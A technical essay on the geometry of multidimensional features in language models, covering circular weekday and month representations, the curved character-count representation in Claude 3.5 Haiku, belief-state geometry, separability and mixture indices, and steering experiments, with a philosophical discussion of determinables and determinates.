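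The count curve contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not linearity in Olah's sense. It lies in a six-dimensional subspace, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of a vector on the curve as the model's confidence in the count. Rotating a curve and adding vectors are linear operations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representation is curved because this lets linear operations do more.

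### Why similarity on a ring produces waves

The waves have a simple mathematical source. Take the four seasons and suppose that a model's vectors for them have a dot product of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the seasons next to them and 0 with the opposite season. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table of similarities is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

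PCA finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the patterns that $S$ only rescales. One is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which drops out because PCA subtracts the average first. The next two are $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, and $S$ multiplies both by 1. They are a cosine and a sine, sampled at quarter turns. Using them as coordinates puts spring at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$, so the four seasons lie on a circle, even though the table records only that neighbouring seasons are similar.

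This works for any ring of $n$ items whose similarity $s(d)$ depends only on the number of steps $d$ between them. Moving every item one place round the ring leaves the matrix unchanged, and waves are the patterns that such a move only slides along. The eigenvalue of a wave with $m$ cycles is

$$\lambda_m = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} s(d)\cos(2\pi m d/n).$$

For twelve months with the same similarities (1, 0.5 for neighbours, otherwise 0), this gives $\lambda_m = 1 + \cos(30° \times m)$. The wave that completes one cycle a year has an eigenvalue of 1.87, the next 1.5 and the one after that 1. Each wave's size in the representation is proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue. The slowest wave therefore fills the first two principal components and looks like a circle, and the faster waves bend that circle into further dimensions.

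Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, pointed out that Engels and colleagues' plots did not show this bending. Mistral's representations of weekdays and months look like circles in two dimensions, but weave up and down when plotted in three.

Modell and colleagues also explain what distances along such a curve mean. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them, such as hues on a colour wheel or years on a timeline. They then make two assumptions. Each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, in a continuous way, and for nearby values the cosine similarity of the two directions is a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. For two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, it follows that

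$$\lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

since $g(0) = 1$. A small step in the feature is therefore a small step along the curve, multiplied by the constant $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. Adding up small steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the feature's values. Straight-line distance has no such guarantee, because it cuts across the bends.

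GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century fit this picture fairly well. Their order along the curve has a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the years' true order. In embeddings from an OpenAI model, colours and calendar dates form loops in roughly the expected order.

Modell and colleagues explain the extra dimensions much as Gurnee and colleagues do. If a network stores only a value $z$ between 0 and 1, a linear readout can only rise or fall with $z$. If it also stores $z^2$, a weighted sum such as $z - z^2$ can peak in the middle, so a later layer could pick out the 1950s with a single linear step. This does not explain why cosine similarity should depend on distance.

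### Curves inherited from text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the similarities back to the training text. They start with word embeddings, which are older and simpler models that learn one fixed vector per word from nothing but which words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries of approximately

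$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is how often word $i$ occurs at all. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the part of this matrix that covers the months has the same structure as the seasons table, and the embeddings have to be waves.

In Wikipedia this is close to true, and co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months. From that, Karkada and colleagues derive the size of each wave as $\sqrt{2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)}$, where $k$ is the wave's frequency and $\sigma$ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades, so slower waves are always larger. For years, which don't wrap around, the same method gives an open, rippled curve much like Diaconis and colleagues' horseshoes. The predicted shapes match both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and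 the activations of large language models.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a circle only because people list neighbouring months together. They removed all co-occurrences between months from a matrix for 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order (the study left out "May"). This happens because many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August, so each month's place in the year can be worked out from the other words it appears with. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The circle reflects the time of year, which influences the use of much of the vocabulary, so it is more than a quirk of a few sentences.

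Their proofs cover only word embeddings, but a language model can change a word's vector depending on context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the vectors for the months get closer to forming a circle from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain.

Word co-occurrence doesn't directly explain the line-break curve either. No word means "the 42nd character of this line", so Haiku can't inherit the curve from how such words occur together. It has to compute the count, yet its representation has much the same ripples. Any pattern of similarity that depends on distance produces Fourier-like ripples, whether a network picked up the pattern from its data or formed it to perform a task. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence about why it is there.

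### Belief states

An earlier line of work predicted a representation's geometry from the process that generated the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can keep a list $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ of the probabilities of each state and update it after every token $x$:

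$$\boldsymbol{\eta}' = \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}}{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

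A linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations to these beliefs reproduced the fractal, even when Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the regression. In a second process, different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. The transformer's activations still differed between such beliefs, but only when all layers were combined. Distances between these activations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

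These toy languages contain no structure beyond the hidden process, and the regressions show that the beliefs are present but not that later layers use them. The triangle is also flat, so this is another multidimensional representation that is compatible with linearity.

We don't yet know whether large models track hidden variables of natural language in this way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for such triangles in pretrained models and warns of a false positive, in which several SAE atoms cover different regions of one variable and only look like a mixture of beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, where a language model writes ordinary text while researchers steer it along one of eight unrelated directions. It also distinguishes a belief about the weekday, which is a probability for each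 of the seven days, from the weekday circle, which is an arrangement of the days themselves, and it isn't clear that the two are related. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds curved manifolds for language models' probability estimates, but only in numerical settings.

### By-product or working part

If the statistics of text are enough to produce a circle in a network's activations, the circle will form whether or not it is useful. Later layers may still learn to compute with it, as they may with any structure that earlier layers provide.

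Steering along the curve is one way to test this. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points between two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated tokens.

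They also ran the experiment in reverse by choosing a natural sequence of outputs, using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it, and checking how closely those activations followed the curve. In the table, "output distance" measures how much the outputs differed from those the model gives without intervention, so lower is better.

| Task | Output distance, along curve | Output distance, straight line | Fit to curve, optimised path ($R^2$) | Fit to curve, straight line ($R^2$) |
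|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental". That seems right for steering, because following the curve is the better way to move a model smoothly from one value to another. Bhalla and colleagues report similarly smooth changes for colours and temperatures.

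The forward experiment is weaker evidence about how the model computes. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to answer Tuesday and Wednesday on the way. The backward experiment is more informative because the optimiser wasn't required to follow the curve. However, it searched only the 32 leading dimensions of the space in which the curve had been fitted, and when the variable was age, the match to the curve was only moderate.

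*Arithmetic in the Wild* places the addition for such questions in layer 18 of the same model, and its probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25. Llama has already done the sum by layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, so the curve may affect how the model expresses an answer without having helped to compute it.

Some curves do affect the model's output. At layer 18, Llama represents the sum on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and 28 neurons (about 0.2% of that layer's MLP) fall into clusters that each handle one period. Probes trained only on ordinary addition could find these circles in the calendar questions, and moving the activation along them changed the month or weekday that Llama gave. The experimenters had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get this effect, which suggests that other components matter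 as well.

Another common test is to damage the relevant subspace. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, added noise to a two-dimensional subspace that holds calendar dates in Llama 3.2 3B, and the model got worse at questions about dates. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model depends on the information in the date subspace, but it doesn't show that the dates form a circle there, because any arrangement would give the same result.

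They also found that the activations at the end of the prompt formed a circle of dates when the question was who is oldest, but separate clusters when it was who was born in summer. Fixed statistics of the training text can't easily explain a shape that depends on the question.

The strongest evidence is a part of the network that works only because of the curve's shape. A boundary head in Haiku applies the same rotation to every count, which is useful only if equal differences in count are roughly equal turns along the curve. No single rotation would work this way on 150 unrelated vectors. For the month circle, the corresponding evidence would be weights that turn every month forward by the same amount, but in Llama 3.1 8B the search for where the model does the addition led to the number circles instead.

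## When several dimensions count as one feature

Specifying a point on the weekday circle takes two numbers, but you can split any plane into two axes and call each axis a feature. You can also call GPT-2 Small's whole 768-dimensional activation one feature. The claim that some features are multidimensional therefore needs a rule for when several dimensions belong together. Engels and colleagues proposed a statistical rule.

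### Separable features and mixtures

Take all the inputs on which a feature is active and plot its values as a cloud of points. Engels and colleagues call the feature reducible if you can rotate and shift the cloud so that its coordinates fall into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The feature is separable, meaning that $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are statistically independent: $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$.
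- The feature is a mixture, meaning that the cloud has two parts that don't overlap, and $\mathbf{b}$ is always zero in one of them: $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$. Here $w$ is the share of points in that part, and $\delta(\mathbf{b})$ puts all the probability on $\mathbf{b} = 0$.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The latitude and longitude of a place are an example of a separable feature. The two numbers always occur together, but they are treated as independent and therefore as two features. Dog breed is an example of a mixture, if each breed has its own direction. A text about a poodle uses the poodle direction and none of the others.

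The separability condition has a precedent in signal processing called independent subspace analysis, which splits a signal into mutually independent groups of components. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that this recovers each group only up to a rotation within its subspace. Independence between groups therefore doesn't determine which pair of axes to use within a two-dimensional group.

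Real data never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned each one into a score. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information (the number of bits that one group of coordinates reveals about the other) and the minimum is over all rotations. A low value means that the feature is close to separable. The ε-mixture index is

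$$M_\varepsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ P\Big(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\Big).$$

In a plane, $\mathbf{v}$ and $c$ define a line, and the index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band around one such line. The band extends $\varepsilon$ times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line on each side. A high value means that one direction often goes unused, as in a mixture.

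With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four simple clouds get these scores:

| Cloud | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two directions that are never active together, in equal shares | 1 | at least 0.5 |
| Points spread evenly around a circle | infinite | 0.22 |
| Seven equally common points on a heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |

The definition needs both conditions because each rules out a cloud that the other doesn't. You can always rotate a Gaussian cloud so that its coordinates are independent, so it is separable even though no narrow band holds many of its points. Two directions that are never active together aren't independent, but a line along one of them holds half of the points.

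On a circle of radius 1, a band through the centre contains only 4.5% of the points. The band containing the most points lies near the rim, where the circle runs almost parallel to it. A line 0.887 from the centre has a typical distance of $\sqrt{0.5 + 0.887^2} \approx 1.134$ from the points, so its band reaches from 0.773 out to the rim. This band covers 78.7° of the circle, or 22% of the points. On the heptagon, a line through two corners contains 2/7 of the points, and no band this narrow contains three corners.

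Strictly speaking, the heptagon meets the mixture condition, because the line through Monday and Tuesday holds 2/7 of the probability and the other five days lie off it. The same argument works for any finite set of points. The heptagon counts as close to irreducible only because the index is a matter of degree.

Engels and colleagues use irreducibility to restate the superposition hypothesis. They describe an activation as a sum of sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features, with far more features than the layer has dimensions. Each feature has its own subspace, and the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from any two of them is at most some small $\delta$. They prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the width of the layer, but the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the features' dimension.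 If this bound is close to the true maximum, training should strongly favor using as few dimensions per feature as possible.

### Searching SAE dictionaries for irreducible features

Finding new features with this definition requires a way to propose candidates. Engels and colleagues use SAEs for this, although each atom is a single direction. Two atoms can span a plane, but if the feature in that plane is irreducible, both would have to be active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with spare capacity should instead learn many atoms pointing in different directions within the plane, so that one or two can reconstruct any given point. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also argues that the standard SAE objective favours these extra directions over a minimal set.

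The search has three steps:

1. Group the atoms into clusters by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product.
2. Take one cluster at a time, and reconstruct the activations from its atoms alone. Ignore inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Run PCA on these reconstructions and compute both indices in the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, then average over the planes.

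Independent subspace analysis uses a similar strategy. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* gives conditions under which the analysis can start with a search for one-dimensional components.

As a check, Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 atoms on artificial activations that lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. When they clustered the atoms, the two clusters matched the planes exactly. They then divided the roughly 25,000 atoms of a layer-7 SAE for GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and looked through about 500 by eye. The circles of days, months and years stood out.

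When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\varepsilon)$, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this research, most GPT-2 clusters have a separability index $S$ below 0.2 and a mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ above 0.4, so they look reducible by both measures. The scores therefore distinguish the three circles from most clusters, but eight other clusters scored higher than the days. The ranking also depends on how the two scores are combined. When they instead ranked each cluster by its better position on two separate lists, one for each index, the days rose to 8th and the years to 12th, while the months fell to 105th.

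In Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 atoms to its two nearest neighbours, dropped the links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected around 2,000 and found the days and months again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

They offer four possible reasons for finding so few:

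- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
- Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may not be powerful enough.
- There may not be many such features.

The search can't distinguish between these. It scores only planes, so it is poorly suited to anything like Claude 3.5 Haiku's six-dimensional count curve. Clustering by direction is also fragile. Seven atoms spaced evenly around a flat circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps them linked. With five atoms the similarity is 0.31, and the same threshold splits the circle into separate clusters unless the atoms also share a component. Grouping atoms by how often they fire together may work better.

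### Weaknesses of the statistical test

Both indices depend on the text as well as the network. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week on a perfect heptagon, and 60% of all mentions of a day are of Monday. A line through Monday then holds at least 60% of the points, so the mixture index is over 0.6, compared with 0.29 if each day were mentioned equally often, even though the network is the same. Similarly, latitude and longitude would be independent if the places in a text filled a rectangle on the map, but real places cluster on continents.

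A two-dimensional projection can also look irreducible when the full set of points is reducible. If a model gives each day of the week its own perpendicular direction, much like the dog breeds, the seven points span six dimensions, and any six of them lie in a flat five-dimensional slice. The mixture index is therefore 6/7, or 0.86, which is about as reducible as seven points can be. But projected onto the right plane, the same points form a regular heptagon, with an index of 0.29. PCA will return that plane if neighbouring days are even slightly more similar than distant ones, because the lowest-frequency wave around the week then has the largest eigenvalue.

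This matters for the real weekdays, since Modell and colleagues showed that the circle in Mistral rises above and dips below its plane. If the activations for each day are tightly bunched, any seven points that span six dimensions have an index of 6/7, however they are arranged. Real activations scatter too much for the index to be that high. Still, Engels and colleagues describe their average over planes as a tractable approximation to the definition, and here the two could disagree badly.

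They also acknowledge that the definition is "purely statistical and not intervention based" and that a graded score may be subjective. In their results, for example, the years of the twentieth century ranked higher than the months, even though years don't wrap around and their apparent circle may only be an arch.

### Dividing the whole space

A researcher could look for the natural divisions of the whole activation space instead of testing candidates one at a time. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, do this by looking for groups of mutually exclusive values. For example, the subject of a sentence can be Alice or Bob, but not both. Such values rarely interfere with one another, so a network can pack them into a shared subspace. It should keep values that often occur together at right angles to each other.

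Engels and colleagues treat exclusivity in almost the opposite way. If Alice and Bob each have a direction and never occur together, the pair is a mixture of two features under their definition. Huang and Hahn instead treat Alice and Bob as two values of one variable. They compare their groups to irreducible features, but the comparison holds only for independence between groups, not for the mixture condition.

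One method rotates the activations, cuts the coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation so that each activation has a close neighbour within every block. Close neighbours are more common when a block holds one variable, because its points lie along a few lines, than when it mixes two variables and the points spread out over a plane. During training, the method also measures the mutual information between blocks and merges those that share too much. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

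Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small using five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, whose role in the model was known from earlier studies. They swapped one block at a time between prompts and scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was spread evenly across blocks to near 1 if almost all of it was in one block. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces from a version of Engels and colleagues' SAE clustering and 0.21 for random blocks. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they reported its best settings on these same tests. Before they adjusted for the blocks' size and variance, SAE clusters did better on two of the five.

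The blocks were too large to show whether a circle is one feature. The smallest had 32 dimensions, so a weekday circle would take up only a small part of a block. The blocks are also exactly perpendicular to each other, so at most 24 of them fit in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, while the multidimensional superposition hypothesis requires more features than dimensions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that every feature has one dimension. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most $K$ atoms, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in sufficiently varied proportions. They prove that the dictionary is essentially unique, because any smaller dictionary that also fits exactly must use at least twice as many atoms on some input. In SAEs for two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,000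 atoms had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 atoms.

Their proof requires any $2K$ atoms to be linearly independent, so if $K$ is at least 2, no three atoms can lie in the same plane. Seven weekday atoms on a flat circle would violate this, but if the circle bends into further dimensions, they might not, and could then be seven features. As with the mixture index, the answer depends on whether the small components outside the plane count.

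### How later layers use the subspace

If features are supposed to be the network's own variables, what matters is how later layers use the subspace. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues sketch a definition along these lines. Let $P$ be the projection onto a candidate subspace, and let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ be the activations for two prompts. Replacing only the part of $\mathbf{x}$ inside the subspace gives

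$$(I - P)\,\mathbf{x} + P\,\mathbf{x}'.$$

If, for every pair in some set of prompts, the model then gives the same answer as for $\mathbf{x}'$, the subspace contains everything that matters for the answer. The subspace is a multidimensional representation if it has two or more dimensions and no subspace with fewer dimensions meets this condition. The representation is reducible if the later layers could process two perpendicular parts of it separately and add the results without changing the answer.

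Engels and colleagues didn't adopt this definition, because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. But it is closer to what a realist about features needs. Moving a point around the weekday circle shows that intervening on a plane is enough to change the answer. This definition also requires testing whether a single direction would be enough and whether the two axes have separate effects.

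If a model added by rotation, the two dimensions it rotated in would count as one feature, because each coordinate of the result depends on both coordinates of the input. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to this. The month circle in Llama 3.1 8B is a weaker candidate, because a model that only converts months into numbers could do that just as well from twelve unrelated directions.

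Such tests need a limit on how the researcher matches activations to variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) recounts a proof that a researcher can find any feature in any model, with interventions that succeed, if the matching function is flexible enough. A linear projection like $P$ is restrictive enough to avoid the worst of this problem, but it assumes that the network represents its variables in flat subspaces.

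### Continuity between values

Olah suggested a different test in his note for Anthropic. He thinks any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so he asks which description is more natural. Continuity would favour the multidimensional description. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between days would carry meaning that a list of seven separate directions would miss.

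Engels and colleagues found some signs of this. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday", the activations shifted slightly towards Sunday, and with phrases such as "very late on Monday" they shifted slightly towards Tuesday. In the Mistral clusters, "weekend" also sits between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the shifts with clock times, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push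 along a direction that separates early from late, and lies outside the weekday plane, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

The gaps between days don't seem to represent doubt about the day either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards along one day's ray, not across to the other day's. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2, later layers changed very little near each day but quickly between days. The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues reported appeared only when the intervention was close to the output.

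By Olah's test, the weekdays look more like seven directions in a ring than one continuous feature, even though they score well on both of Engels and colleagues' indices. Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the step-like response because researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. The time-of-day result doesn't depend on that response, but it does depend on the choice of concept. There are only seven weekdays, and a ring for something that varies continuously, such as colour, might pass the same test.

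## Discrete properties or values of a continuous variable

A list of a model's features could include the days of the week as seven entries, each present or absent in a given text, or as one entry, "day of the week", whose value is a position on a ring. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B that the gaps between days are empty seems to favour seven entries, but it is also consistent with a single variable that takes only seven values.

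### Determinables and determinates

In 1921 the logician W. E. Johnson called colour and shape "determinables", and red and circular "determinates" of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, to have a determinate is to have its determinable in a specific way. Red is a determinate of colour but also a determinable, because scarlet is a determinate of red.

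Two of the marks listed in that article help decide whether a group of properties belongs to one variable. Determinates at the same level exclude one another, since nothing can be both red and blue all over. They are also comparable, since red is more like orange than like blue. "In French" and "about the Golden Gate Bridge" have neither mark, because a text can be both and there is no scale on which they are near or far apart. The days of the week have both marks, since every date falls on exactly one day and Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Friday.

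Neither mark requires a continuum. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser models a determinable as a space with one axis for each way its determinates can differ (hue, saturation and brightness for colour), and the values along an axis can be discrete or continuous. Denby models a determinable as a set of points with distances between them, plus a rule that assigns each object to a point, which is close to how Modell and colleagues define a feature of a language model. Seven points for the days of the week, with calendar distances between them, would satisfy either model.

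The weekdays could be seven unrelated properties, one variable with seven values, or a variable with further values between any two days. "Midnight on Tuesday" is a value of the determinable "time of the week", not of "day of the week", which has only seven values. Tuesday is a coarse determinate of time of the week, as red is of colour. Looking for midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday on the ring tests whether the ring represents time of the week.

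Huang and Hahn point out that values can share a small subspace if they exclude one another. Suppose a model keeps the days on a flat circle of radius 1 and adds the vectors for Monday (no turn) and Wednesday (two sevenths of a turn). The sum points to one seventh of a turn, which is Tuesday, and has length 1.25. The result would therefore represent a slightly intense Tuesday instead of both days.

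Philosophers disagree about whether a determinable, such as being blue, is anything more than its determinates, such as being navy or cerulean. On one view, being blue is just being some specific shade of blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rosen's objection that someone with no concept of cerulean can still know a great deal about blue. A similar question for a network is whether any operation applies to the variable as a whole. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku apply such an operation, because they rotate every character count by the same amount rather than following a separate rule for each count.

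### Rays and the values between them

In his note for Anthropic, Olah describes a linear multidimensional feature as a family of rays. Scaling a point on the ring doesn't change its meaning, so each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature, and the whole feature is something like an infinite, continuous collection of them. No ray is preferred over the others, so a list that counted each one as a feature would be infinite. Olah leaves open whether some of these multidimensional features do have a preferred set of rays.

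Engels and colleagues found shifts in Mistral 7B with "very early" and "very late" that seemed to favour Olah's continuous reading, and "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. But the plain day names sat in clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Engels and colleagues don't require continuity in their definition of an irreducible feature, though they thought it would make the circle look more like an intrinsic feature that represents time.

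Gupta and colleagues later ran controls that undercut most of that evidence. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that gave both a clock time and a day. The main direction for clock time was at 88° to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. In the philosophers' terms, the model seems to have two determinables, day of the week and time of day, rather than a single "time of the week".

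Gupta and colleagues also found evidence that some rays are privileged. They took many points on and around the ring in layer 2 and measured how much a small change in the activation at each point would alter layer 28. The model was least sensitive at the seven days, and these insensitive regions extended outwards from the ring like spokes, with more sensitive regions between them. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, while in GPT-2 XL it was clear mainly for movement around the ring.

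They then looked at about 33,000 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters. When they swapped the final day for each of the other six, they found that the preceding text shifted all seven points together but didn't rotate them around the ring. This is less surprising given that they read the activations at the weekday itself, where the residual stream starts out as one of only seven word vectors.

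### Two descriptions of the line-break count

The number of characters so far in a line is a better candidate for a continuous variable. It is always a whole number, but no token names it, and 150 values lie close together along one curve. Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's representation of it both as a set of discrete properties and as values of a continuous variable.

In a dictionary of 10 million atoms, Gurnee and colleagues found ten for the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. At most counts two atoms are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. These ten atoms are enough to reconstruct the average activations for all 150 counts quite closely. The number of features therefore depends on whether we count the single variable, the ten atoms,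 or the 150 values for which the researchers trained separate probes.

"When Models Manipulate Manifolds: The Geometry of a Counting Task" treats the atoms and the curve as two views of the same object. The count is either a pattern of active atoms or a position along the curve, and a boundary head is either a table of interactions between atoms or a rotation of the curve. The paper says the discrete view carries a "complexity tax", though it doesn't call either view false. If the count and the line width each have ten atoms, a boundary head has up to 100 interactions between them, and a reader would have to notice the pattern in the table. On the curve, a single offset describes what the head does.

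Still, Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they could have found the curve without the atoms. They had first tried to understand the task using only probes and interventions, and this went badly. They were training one-dimensional probes and didn't know to separate the character count from the line width. They learned from the atoms which quantities to look for, and seeing several atoms active at once suggested a curve. Even then, dozens of atoms that all seemed to be vaguely about newlines confused them until they tested the atoms on artificial text with known line widths.

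Drawing the curve also requires knowing the variable in advance and labelling every activation with its value. That is easy for a character count but hard for less clearly defined concepts. Gurnee and colleagues used only the atoms for the parts of the task that involve the meaning of words.

### Where the predictions differ

If both descriptions predict the same activations for every input and the same outputs under every intervention, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. The character count nearly meets this condition on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues say that the atoms describe the representation completely, apart from reconstruction error.

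The error suggests, though, that the atoms only approximate the curve. The curve rebuilt from the ten atoms has slight kinks near each atom, as happens when short pieces approximate a smooth curve. If Haiku built its curve from these ten vectors, the original activations should have the same kinks, and the kinks would not appear in the error.

Larger differences should appear outside the usual range of inputs, starting with values that a model never saw in training. A rule learned on some values should carry over to the rest if the model treats them all as one variable, but not if it treats them as separate properties that each need their own rule. For example, a head that rotates every count by the same angle should work at an unfamiliar line width, provided that the model places the width correctly on the curve. This is hard to test with weekdays or small numbers, because there are only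 seven weekdays and a model trained on web text has seen almost every small number. Kantamneni and Tegmark withheld some numbers when they fitted their helix, but GPT-J had seen those numbers in training. A proper test would need a model trained on text with some values removed.

Interventions between two known values are easier to run. They should produce something intermediate if the variable is continuous, and a jump or nonsense if the properties are discrete. *The Shape of Beliefs* gives a numerical example in which a language model's estimate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The experimenters started from activations for a mean of 300 and aimed for 500. Moving along the fitted curve shifted the mean towards 500 and kept the spread close to 100. Going halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave a much larger spread. The estimate therefore has usable intermediate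 values, although they lie along a curve.

For weekdays, moving the point in an early layer produces a jump. That isn't decisive either, because a model trained on only seven values hasn't been trained on the gaps between them. The task can also force a jump. Engels and colleagues tried 100 angles around the circle and recorded the top answer for each. Since the answer to their question was always a weekday, even a perfectly continuous representation would have divided the circle into sectors.

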